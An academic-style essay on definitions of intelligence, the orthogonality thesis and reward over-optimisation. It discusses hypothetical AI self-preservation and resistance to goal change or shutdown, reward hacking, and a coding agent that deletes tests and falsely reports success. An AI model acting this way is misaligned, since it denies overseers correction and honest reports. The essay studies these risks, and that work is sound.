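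Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has a roughly fixed speed and memory, so it has to ration them. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value the longer it takes. The tasks may be about anything, including things the system has no method for. By adaptation, Wang means trying to use past experience to deal with the future, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the future turns out to be unlike the past, an adjustment may make things worse and still count as intelligent.

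*On the universal definition of intelligence* ranks this definition among the closest to a consensus. However, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, which would better match how people talk about animals and human experts. That seems reasonable, because a system that adjusted sensibly to everything it had seen but still failed at every task would be an odd example of intelligence.

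Wang would not call exhaustive chess search intelligent on any machine. On a real computer, the search takes no account of the time available. On an imaginary computer fast enough to finish, the program would have sufficient resources, and Wang would say it was merely computing, which means following a fixed procedure to a fixed answer. He regards an unchanging ability as the opposite of intelligence, but he doesn't think it is always worse, because instinct is usually simpler and more efficient in surroundings that hardly change.

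Limited computing power is only half of Wang's condition, as another of Shannon's examples shows. In the game of Nim, players take matches from piles. A player can find out who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Piles of 1, 4 and 5 matches are 001, 100 and 101, with two ones in the first column, none in the second and two in the third, so the next player to move will lose. Shannon mentions that somebody had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly this way. It needed very little time or memory, but Wang would presumably not call it intelligent either, because its makers had given it all the knowledge it needed.

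Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, reached a similar view by studying how people and firms decide, and called it bounded rationality. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes the designs he mostly worked on, known as satisficing designs, which deliberate only until they find an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". If the workshop program had an aspiration level of 6 and considered normal speed first, it would find an expected utility of 6.8 and stop, without discovering that releasing the guard would do better. If it considered releasing the guard first, it would stop there instead, so satisficing saves effort but does not make the program careful.

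Simon thought a chess player with limited time would be irrational to try to search the game to the end, since the player would never make a first move. His view of a player with unlimited time is less clear. He and Allen Newell described general intelligent action as behaviour suited to a system's ends and its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". But Wang points out that Simon used bounded rationality mainly to explain human behaviour, not to define AI. Wang also thinks bounded rationality is a weaker requirement than his own definition, because a system could satisfy it by accepting only tasks that it can already handle.

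François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, focuses instead on prior knowledge and experience as the limited resources. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses them to acquire new skills. If one program plays a new game well after ten practice games, and another that started with the same knowledge needs ten million, the first is more intelligent. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A program written to search chess exhaustively would rate low on this measure, because its author supplied the method and it acquired no skill of its own.

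Chollet's measure gives little reason to mark down an unlimited search program that could play any new game perfectly from its rules, without practice. He mentions that computing time and energy could also be counted, but he leaves them out of his main formula. His definition therefore penalises a machine for needing a lot of data, but not necessarily for needing a lot of computation. AIXI might do rather well on it, since it uses unlimited computation to learn as much as it can from each observation.

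### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian start with a perfectly rational agent, a pure maximiser, and put it in a chess tournament. A program that searches to the end of the game would choose the right move in every position, but it would lose on time because it doesn't account for the clock.

One could tell the program to count the cost of thinking. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed this in 1971, but working out how much to think also takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian's answer is to stop asking for the best action, or the best amount of thought before each action, and to ask for the best program as a whole. They call a program that meets this standard bounded-optimal:

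Best program = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every l in L(M)

- M is the machine, with its particular speed and memory.
- L(M) is the set of all programs that M can run.
- E is the set of environments that the machine may face, with a probability for each.
- V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments, including anything lost through delay.
- "argmax" means the program l that makes V largest.

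"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" gives the example of a machine that sorts letters. It has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives, or it jams. It has three procedures for reading an address. The quickest takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, the next takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If letters arrive every 6 seconds, the best program uses the 5-second procedure, because the slowest can't finish in time. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes only 3.5 seconds, so the best program uses it instead. The best program therefore depends on the machine's speed, even when the goal and the letters are the same.

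Bounded optimality is still maximisation, but over programs instead of actions. The designer uses the utility function to judge the result, but the program need not contain that function or calculate any expected utility, so it need not be a pure maximiser. For example, a chess program made up of good rules of thumb could beat every program that tries to calculate the best move. A pure maximiser with poor shortcuts may be far from bounded-optimal.

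The definition of bounded optimality doesn't include a way to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, which could hold 2^(2^26) different programs. That is about 10^(20 million), so trying them all would take far more computation than the chess search that bounded optimality was meant to avoid. At least one of the programs must be the best under tournament conditions, but Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which.

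Wang objects that his own system can't just choose from a given set of programs. It has to put together a new procedure for each problem, under time pressure it can't predict. But a program that improvises this way is still in L(M), and it would be the best program there if improvising worked often enough.

Limits on time and memory also don't protect the worker in the workshop, because the best program for a slow computer will still release the guard if it has time to calculate that doing so increases utility.

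### Lacking intelligence or not needing it

A machine with unlimited resources would not need Shannon's piece values, Simon's aspiration levels or any other shortcut. It might still be intelligent, just as a person with unlimited money might still be thrifty. To find out, we would have to limit the machine's resources, as we would have to put the person on a budget.

The chess search fails that kind of trial because, when a clock is running, it cannot stop early and play the best move found so far. It lacks the ability to economise that Wang and Simon consider so important. But that ability would make no difference to a machine without limits, so the question is whether having it should decide if such a machine is intelligent.

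AIXI is a harder case for the critics because it has unlimited computing power but not unlimited knowledge. Leike and Hutter note that infinite computation would make chess, Go and backgammon trivial, but that predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting a nephew would still seem difficult. AIXI has to learn such things from experience, which is part of what Wang requires. But he does not count this as intelligence, because AIXI still chooses by going through all the possibilities.

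Wang quotes Legg and Hutter's answer that adding resource limits to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every possible machine has limits, the definition need not mention them. If engineers somehow escaped the limits, it would be strange to say that the astonishingly able machine they built was not intelligent. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit. This is weak evidence, because a machine with unlimited resources would get a perfect score instantly.

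He is more convincing when he says that people don't usually regard trying every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. But this seems to be an objection to the method, and it applies even when time is plentiful. A machine can try all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock in a moment, and nobody would call that clever. Yet if the owner chose the number at random and left no clues, a brilliant person could do no better. Whether exhaustive search looks stupid depends largely on whether the searcher could have noticed something that made it unnecessary.

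Defenders of AIXI can also say that an ideal can define a scale even if nothing reaches the top of it. Engineers rate engines against the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with the highest efficiency that physics allows. To reach that efficiency, it would have to run infinitely slowly and would deliver no power, but it is still a useful standard. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI can only serve as an ideal, but they add that ordinary computation must be able to approach an ideal agent if the ideal is to guide practical work. Their modified AIXI meets this condition only in a weak sense, because the computation takes an unknown length of time.

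This reply is sound but incomplete. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* does rank ordinary programs by the reward they can expect, and the ranking is coherent even though no real machine can take the top place. But it ignores how long a program takes to act. In Hutter's framework the environment waits for each action, so a program that answers in a second gets the same score as one that makes the same choices after a thousand years. Newman would have thought that absurd. Russell and Subramanian's formula corrects this by letting delays affect utility, while still treating more expected utility as better.

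The choice of definition also matters when a machine improves. Under bounded optimality, a computer that gets faster can still run its old programs at their old pace, so its best program does at least as well as before. Under Wang's definition, a computer that became fast enough for everything anyone might ask of it would stop being intelligent, even though it could do everything it did before and more. Wang can answer that this will never happen to a real machine, because there will always be tasks for which it has too little time or knowledge.

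That answer also covers the paperclip maximiser. As a physical machine, it would have finite memory, and its opponents could act before it finished thinking. It would meet problems it had not been prepared for, and would have to learn from experience which of its plans produced paperclips. If it coped well with these conditions, it could satisfy Wang's definition with paperclips as its only goal.

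## Would an intelligent agent question its own goal?

A paperclip maximiser that learned from experience and used its limited time well might still seem stupid, because it would never ask what the paperclips were for. Barak expected highly intelligent machines to see the danger of over-optimising, and Loosemore expected them to find and repair the fault in their own design. Both hoped that an intelligent machine would keep its goal in check even if its programmer had built in no safeguard.

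### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent need not question its own goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The thesis covers final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and not instrumental goals, which it pursues as steps towards something else.

"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" limits the claim to which combinations are logically possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence some particular goal might be hard in practice.

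*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a short argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that such an agent is possible. Suppose a machine can work out how many paperclips would result from each of its possible actions. That is a question of fact, and the machine can answer it without wanting anything. If an engineer then connects the answer to the machine's motors, so that it takes whichever action yields the most paperclips, the machine is a paperclip maximiser. The paper adds that a possible agent may still be unlikely. For example, a species that strives for its own extinction is logically possible, but natural selection is unlikely to produce one.

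Philosophers have long argued about whether reason can determine what anyone should want. David Hume thought that belief never moves a person to act without some desire. Immanuel Kant thought that more rational beings would see more clearly what is right and be more strongly moved to do it. If Hume was right, the orthogonality thesis is easy to defend, because a machine could learn any number of facts without acquiring a new final goal.

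Bostrom says his argument does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. If some beliefs can, an agent might still have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Engineers might also build a machine so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Even if every fully rational agent would grasp certain moral facts and act on them, Bostrom thinks a superb planner could lack whatever faculty grasps them. This last defence works because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning and prediction, and his critics have concentrated on that definition.

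### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine a standard argument that AI could cause human extinction, reconstructing it from two premises.

- **Control:** people may realistically build a superintelligent AI, and it would escape human control.
- **Orthogonality:** a system's intelligence, however high, puts no limit on which goals it can have.
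- **Conclusion:** such an AI would be an existential risk, meaning that it could bring about human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The control premise is about a machine that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. They call this general intelligence and take it to include the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. Because the argument uses the word in two senses, its conclusion doesn't follow. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence would not fix this, because orthogonality would then hold for only one part of the machine's intelligence.

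Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, someone has to explain why a machine that outthinks us in almost every area could not reconsider its goals, as people do when their aims conflict. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon list four possible explanations: the machine cannot reflect on its goals, it can but never would, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the result. They reject all four because people sometimes do reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly.

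If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to explain how the machine becomes dangerous. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is no threat to anyone because it deals only with the board. Müller and Cannon call the set of things that count as relevant to a problem its frame. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that widens its frame to include electricity, computing power and its opponents' psychology, because they all affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who carries out orders within a fixed problem, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that could take over the world would have to be more like the general. They ask why such a machine would widen its frame to include everything except the merits of its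 own goal.

To show how odd this would be, they imagine a vastly improved Go program called "AlphaGo+++" and list the thoughts that believers in the standard argument seem to accept it could have. Here are some of them.

| Supposedly possible for the program | Supposedly impossible |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery |
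| I can't win if somebody turns me off | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances | World domination may cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal |

Müller and Cannon find the line between the columns arbitrary, but they consider two extra assumptions that might justify it. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would leave the program nothing to find out. But people who warn of extinction have neither stated nor defended this assumption, and it would force them to admit that extinction is bad only by their own standards. The second is that the program might see that its goal was wrong yet lack any motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon doubt that this is possible, and they point out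 that anyone who relies on it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They still think a purely instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say they may have missed a better argument for existential risk.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, and goes through the four explanations one at a time. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any thinking that people can. He also agrees that it would act on a revised goal, because in AI a system's goal is simply what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal. He defends the remaining explanation, that it would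 reflect on its goal but almost never revise it. His reason is that it would have to compare goals by some standard, and its present goal is the only standard it has.

Häggström then separates two meanings of "accessible", Müller and Cannon's word for the thoughts a program can have. A thought is weakly accessible if the program can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the program can also conclude that it is true. Every thought in the table is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But greater intelligence can make a false thought less strongly accessible, and Häggström gives the example of the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means the number of Go games won, killing all humans without changing that number has a utility of zero, so the program would be right to reject the claim that the utility is negative.

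By "negative utility", Müller and Cannon surely meant something other than the program's own score, and Häggström considers this too. He substitutes measures that don't depend on the program, such as violations of the Ten Commandments or the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The program could easily work out that killing everyone would be terrible by both measures, but it would still go ahead, because neither has anything to do with winning at Go.

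This seems to refute the table, because the program can have all the thoughts in the right-hand column, at least as accurate reports of what people value, without any of them changing what it does.

The argument about frames isn't much stronger. The general in Müller and Cannon's example gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, and nothing in the story leads her to ask whether the war is worth winning. With a wider frame she can consider more means and consequences, but she still judges them by the same final goal. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score, is a more extreme case. It plans across every environment that a computer could simulate, yet Müller and Cannon agree that it cannot revise its reward function. So an agent can, at least in theory, consider almost everything and still keep a fixed goal.

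Häggström's broader claim, that all intelligence should count as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample, is harder to accept. He says he would be "hard-pressed to suggest any aspect of intelligence" that did not serve some goal. But it is too easy to find a goal for any ability. The ability to judge whether a goal is worthwhile, for example, serves the goal of having worthwhile goals. An agent with that ability and that goal might well give up paperclips, so even if nobody found a counterexample, that would not show that intelligent agents keep their goals.

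Häggström needs only the narrower claim that a machine could be capable enough to escape control without being disposed to replace its final goal with a better one. Müller and Cannon's main evidence against this is that people revise their goals. This shows only that general intelligence can come with such a disposition, not that it must. Häggström suggests that people may be flexible only because they don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any. That suggestion is speculative, but his case doesn't depend on it.

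The charge of equivocation therefore holds if "general intelligence" includes, by definition, a readiness to revise goals for good reasons. But the control premise doesn't depend on that definition, because a machine could outmanoeuvre people through broad competence alone. If "general intelligence" means broad competence in both premises, the argument is no longer equivocal. It still depends on the orthogonality thesis holding for broadly competent machines, and it shows only that a machine with a disastrous goal is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

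### Why a maximiser would keep its goal

Häggström's point about standards is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an agent that values only paperclips is considering valuing only thumbtacks instead.

| Choice | Paperclips it expects | Thumbtacks it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its present goal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Change its goal | 10 | 5,000 |

The agent chooses using its current utility function, which counts only paperclips, so keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and changing it is worth 10. The 5,000 thumbtacks would matter to the agent only after the change. Bostrom calls this reason to protect a final goal "goal-content integrity". This reason doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which a competent agent will drop as soon as it finds a better way to achieve its final goal.

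The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, since it assumes that machines can have stable final goals. That assumption is safe for a program whose author gave it a utility function and no other basis for choosing, but much less safe for a machine that picked up its aims during training, because nobody may know whether it has a fixed final goal.

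In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to the argument on different grounds. They deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. Suppose the agent stops valuing paperclips at noon and makes thumbtacks all afternoon. It no longer has the paperclip goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

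The objection works for an agent that cares only about the present moment, or that judges each moment by whatever it will value then. It doesn't work for the agent in the table, whose utility function counts all future paperclips. Just before noon that agent can choose between an expected 1,000 and an expected 10, and by the definition of a pure maximiser it takes the 1,000. A critic quoted in the online discussion of the paper writes such preferences as

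E[Σ V_t0(s_t)]

where s_t is the state of the world at time t, V_t0 is the value that the agent's present goal gives to that state, and E means the expected total. The critic thinks people are likely to build AIs like this because people are roughly like this themselves. Southan and colleagues may be right about what rationality requires in general, but a pure maximiser with a long-term goal still has a reason to keep it.

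### When a maximiser would change its goal

An agent can sometimes advance its current goal by replacing it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, say that this will usually require three things. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function.

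One of their cases is about promises. Suppose the agent will gain 100 paperclips if Alice cooperates, and it promises her a reward that will use up 20. Once she has cooperated, giving her the reward would only lose paperclips, so the agent won't do it. Alice foresees this and refuses to cooperate, and the agent gets nothing. Now suppose it visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 50. It will then keep its promise, so Alice can trust it, and it ends up with 80 paperclips. Since 80 is better than nothing by the old function, the agent has reason to make the change.

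An agent can also gain by changing what it wants when it bargains or is threatened. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent known to hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents will both leave with nothing. An agent can discourage blackmailers by making itself hate giving in. An agent whose original goal counts paperclips of any colour can even profit from its enemies by making itself hate green ones, so that they produce green paperclips to hurt it.

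Becoming incapable of lying is riskier. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if unsure. An agent known to be honest will announce a strong castle, so if it says nothing, the attacker concludes that the castle is weak. If an agent loses 10 in a raid and 100 when its castle is destroyed, the honest agent loses 50 on average, while an agent that everyone knows can lie loses only 10.

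In a more dramatic case from Häggström, a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser compares the numbers and rewrites its goal. Without the offer of the heap, it would be much less willing to give in. Using the earlier figures, if it believes the threat with probability p, refusing is worth (1 − p) × 1,000 and obeying is worth 10, so it gives in only if p is above 99%.

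A series of sensible changes to an agent's goal can leave it opposed to what it first wanted. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each agreeing to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. The extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under their new utility functions, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was bad by the standard of its original goal, but its allies might then have trusted it less.

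How much an agent would change its goal would depend on how powerful the agents around it are. An agent far stronger than all others doesn't need to influence them and can keep its goal. An agent among a few powerful others would probably change its goal somewhat. Where many equally matched agents are barely surviving, Miller and colleagues expect each to give up nearly all of its original goal to influence the others, until their goals are almost the same.

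Miller and colleagues present these cases as violations of the orthogonality thesis, but the cases count only against the stronger of the two versions they distinguish. The strong version is that nearly any intelligence and goal can go together in every environment, while the weak version is that nearly any such pair can go together in some environment. Bostrom's "in principle" seems closer to the weak one, and he had already listed similar exceptions, including an agent that drops part of its goal because storing it takes too many resources. In all these cases the agent changes because the change serves its existing goal. Barak and Loosemore would need it to decide instead that paperclips aren't worth having.

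### Would moral truth change its mind?

Häggström concedes that most of this reasoning would fail if three claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't give it a probability of zero, so he thinks the possibility reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

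*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree on them. But it leaves open what those truths are and how anyone would discover them, and it says the AI would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to. Those truths might not be good for us. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in a later book, considered a superintelligence acting on the truth that only pleasure has value, if that were the truth. It would convert matter, including people, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way.

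In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) rejects two arguments that a superintelligence would have to be good. One starts from the idea that intelligent people tend to be better at moral reasoning, as at everything else. To support this idea, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Dung replies that the argument misconstrues the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent. The thesis allows a superintelligence to be excellent at moral reasoning without having moral goals, just as a skilled con artist needs to know what honest people expect. The scientists were also human, and most of them presumably cared about other people to begin with.

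The other argument combines objective moral truths with internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be wrong motivates a person not to do it. Dung thinks this argument rests on a misunderstanding of internalism. On a common version of internalism, a moral judgement brings some motivation, but other motives can outweigh it. If the paperclip maximiser's reluctance to kill were worth 50 paperclips to it, it would still kill for 1,000. Ruling this out would require a version of internalism on which moral motives always win, which is much harder to believe about people, let alone machines.

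Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered several ways in which intelligence might make an AI kinder. Benevolence might serve the AI's other goals, the AI might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged these routes insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepared for them. The first is unreliable because an AI that helps people only while they are useful has no reason to continue afterwards. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suggest that people still tend to assume, without saying so, that better-performing AI will also be more moral.

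### Can intelligence do without values?

Francis Heylighen (2026), of the Free University of Brussels, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that separating intelligence from values was a mistake from the start, because the two evolved together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is judging the berry and predicting illness at the same time. Animals also need values to pick out what to notice, since without them they would have far too much to consider. The possibilities multiply in language much as they do in chess. Heylighen calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 different 500-word answers. He concludes that a machine trying to judge everything by a single utility function would never finish.

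He says that large language models avoid this problem because they learn both what is relevant and human values from human writing. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose using human flesh as raw material, because almost nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation. He therefore concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

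Heylighen makes a good case that a capable agent needs some way of deciding what to ignore, but this doesn't have to be a set of humane values. Shannon's chess machine used piece values to avoid searching the whole game, and they served only the goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn which facts tend to matter for paperclips. Heylighen might reply that such shortcuts work only in narrow areas, and nobody has shown that they could guide a single-minded agent through the whole world. But this is a practical doubt, and Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. Human writing also includes many murderers and swindlers, so a model trained on it can presumably continue a villain's plan as well as a decent person's.

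Heylighen also predicts that if a developer forced a language model to maximise one utility function, the model would become less creative, but would look for loopholes and raise its score in ways nobody wanted. If so, a system can be clever enough to exploit a bad goal and still lack the wisdom to question it.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) claims to have evidence against orthogonality. Its researchers used a language model to analyse 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction in which an AI or robot made a decision. The most common reason for a bad decision was that the machine had misunderstood its instructions (14.8%). Modern language models mostly disagreed with the fictional machines and agreed with people, and the researchers suggest that an AI that makes such trivial mistakes is unlikely to become broadly powerful. This is some evidence about what current training methods tend to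 produce, but it is little evidence about a paperclip maximiser, which may understand its makers and not share their aims.

### Intelligence and wisdom

*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a forum post, argues that a mind that never questions its goal lacks general intelligence. The post imagines running every program that fits on some finite hardware in a simulated Earth and picking the one that makes the most paperclips. The winner would never ask "why am I doing this?", and the post concludes that it would be only a collection of specialised skills. Its author adds in the comments that robots with true general intelligence would generally beat such a machine. But the search included every program, so no general intelligence that runs on the same hardware can make more paperclips than the winner. If the winner never questions its goal, then doing so would not have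 helped it make more paperclips.

Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, calls what is missing "wisdom". In *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), he describes intelligence as accepting a goal and optimising for it, and wisdom as asking whether anyone should optimise for that goal at all. One of his examples is a coding agent told to clean up a repository, the store of a project's files. It deletes the tests that would have revealed faults, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang wants designers to add a separate layer that makes a system settle, before it acts, how far ahead it counts consequences, whose interests it counts, and which losses nobody could undo.

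Chang considers the objection that wisdom is just more intelligence, since a cleverer agent would look further ahead and avoid irreversible losses. His answer relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, which he takes as established, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the thesis. Some of his examples favour the objection. He describes a patient who takes painkillers for a bad back and ignores the injury causing the pain. If the patient wants to be healthy, this is poor planning, and more foresight would correct it. The same is true of the coding agent if it was trying to do what its user wanted.

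The paperclip maximiser is the better example for Chang, because more foresight would only help it make more paperclips. To reject that goal, it would need some standard other than paperclips. Chang says designers must install wisdom, and he doesn't expect a machine to work out such a standard by being clever. He leaves hard cases and changes of values to people with legitimate authority over the system.

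## Does maximising without constraints work well?

If a machine won't question its own goal, its designers will have to restrain it. The sceptic in the 2023 exchange thought designers would want to do so anyway, because an optimiser without constraints or regularisation would be useless before it became dangerous. Overfitting is a common way for optimisers to become useless.

### Overfitting and its remedies

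Suppose the workshop's owner gives a program the records of 20 past batches and asks for a rule that predicts how many paperclips will be faulty. The program can keep adding special cases until its rule matches every record, including one for a batch that was damaged when somebody dropped a box. The resulting rule predicts the next batch badly, despite fitting the records perfectly.

One remedy is early stopping. The owner keeps five records back and tests the rule on them after each round of training. If the error on those five goes 11, 8, 9, 13 while the error on the other fifteen falls from 10 to 6 to 3 to 1, the owner stops after the second round. Regularisation gets a similar result by adding a penalty to the error, such as one point for each special case. A rule with an error of 1 and 15 special cases then totals 16, which is worse than the total of 9 for a rule with an error of 6 and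 three special cases. Barak says on Windows on Theory that protecting against over-optimisation often comes down to "tuning a single hyperparameter", a setting the designer chooses, such as the size of this penalty.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score on the records is a proxy for accuracy on future batches. More records would improve this proxy, but more data of the same kind doesn't help when the measure leaves something out. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball but learned only to look as if it was grasping it, because the people giving the feedback could reward only what they saw. Most goals outside games have this problem. For example,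 a hospital can count discharges, but its goal is healthy patients.

### The best-looking of 100 options

A proxy can be quite inaccurate and still be worth maximising. Suppose a program has to choose one of 100 plans, whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program sees only a score for each plan, which is the true value plus a measurement error drawn separately from the same distribution. It picks the plan with the highest score.

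- The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
- The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the winning score averages about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.
- True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winning score is true value, which is about 1.8.

The plan is worth only half its score, but a plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average. With 10,000 plans to choose from, the winning score would average about 5.4 and the true value about 2.7, so the program would overestimate its plan by more but also end up with a better plan. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that the true share of a high score equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If all errors were like this, an optimiser without any regularisation would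 be useful, and searching harder would make it more useful.

Larger errors can change this completely. Suppose that one measurement in a hundred also adds a random error of between 0 and 1,000 to the score.

| Plans examined | True value of the winner, ordinary errors | True value of the winner, with occasional failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | About 0 |

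Among 1,000 plans, about ten have wildly inflated scores, and the highest-scoring plan is nearly always the most inflated of these. Its true value hardly affects whether it is chosen, so on average it is no better than a random plan.

The failures in this example stop at 1,000. A heavy-tailed error has no such limit, and its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider errors that are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail. They prove that as the program requires higher scores, the average true value of the options that pass falls back to the average of all options, so the gain from optimising disappears.

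This fits the sceptic's guess rather well, since the program becomes useless but not dangerous. Although "catastrophic" sounds alarming, under the theorem the program's owner is no worse off than someone who chose at random. The true value can fall below that level only if whatever raises the score also does damage.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models face this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then optimise the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

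Finding out how far such optimisation can go requires checking the results against real preferences many times, and paying people to do this is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and called its scores "gold". They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

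They measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability after optimisation. If the original model gives each of two answers half the time and the optimised one gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the KL is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

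Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β means over-optimisation does more harm. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, returns to 0 when d is 4, and is negative after that. Picking the best of 100 answers corresponds to a d of about 1.9, and the best of 60,000 to about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using runs of up to 1,000 answers and tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

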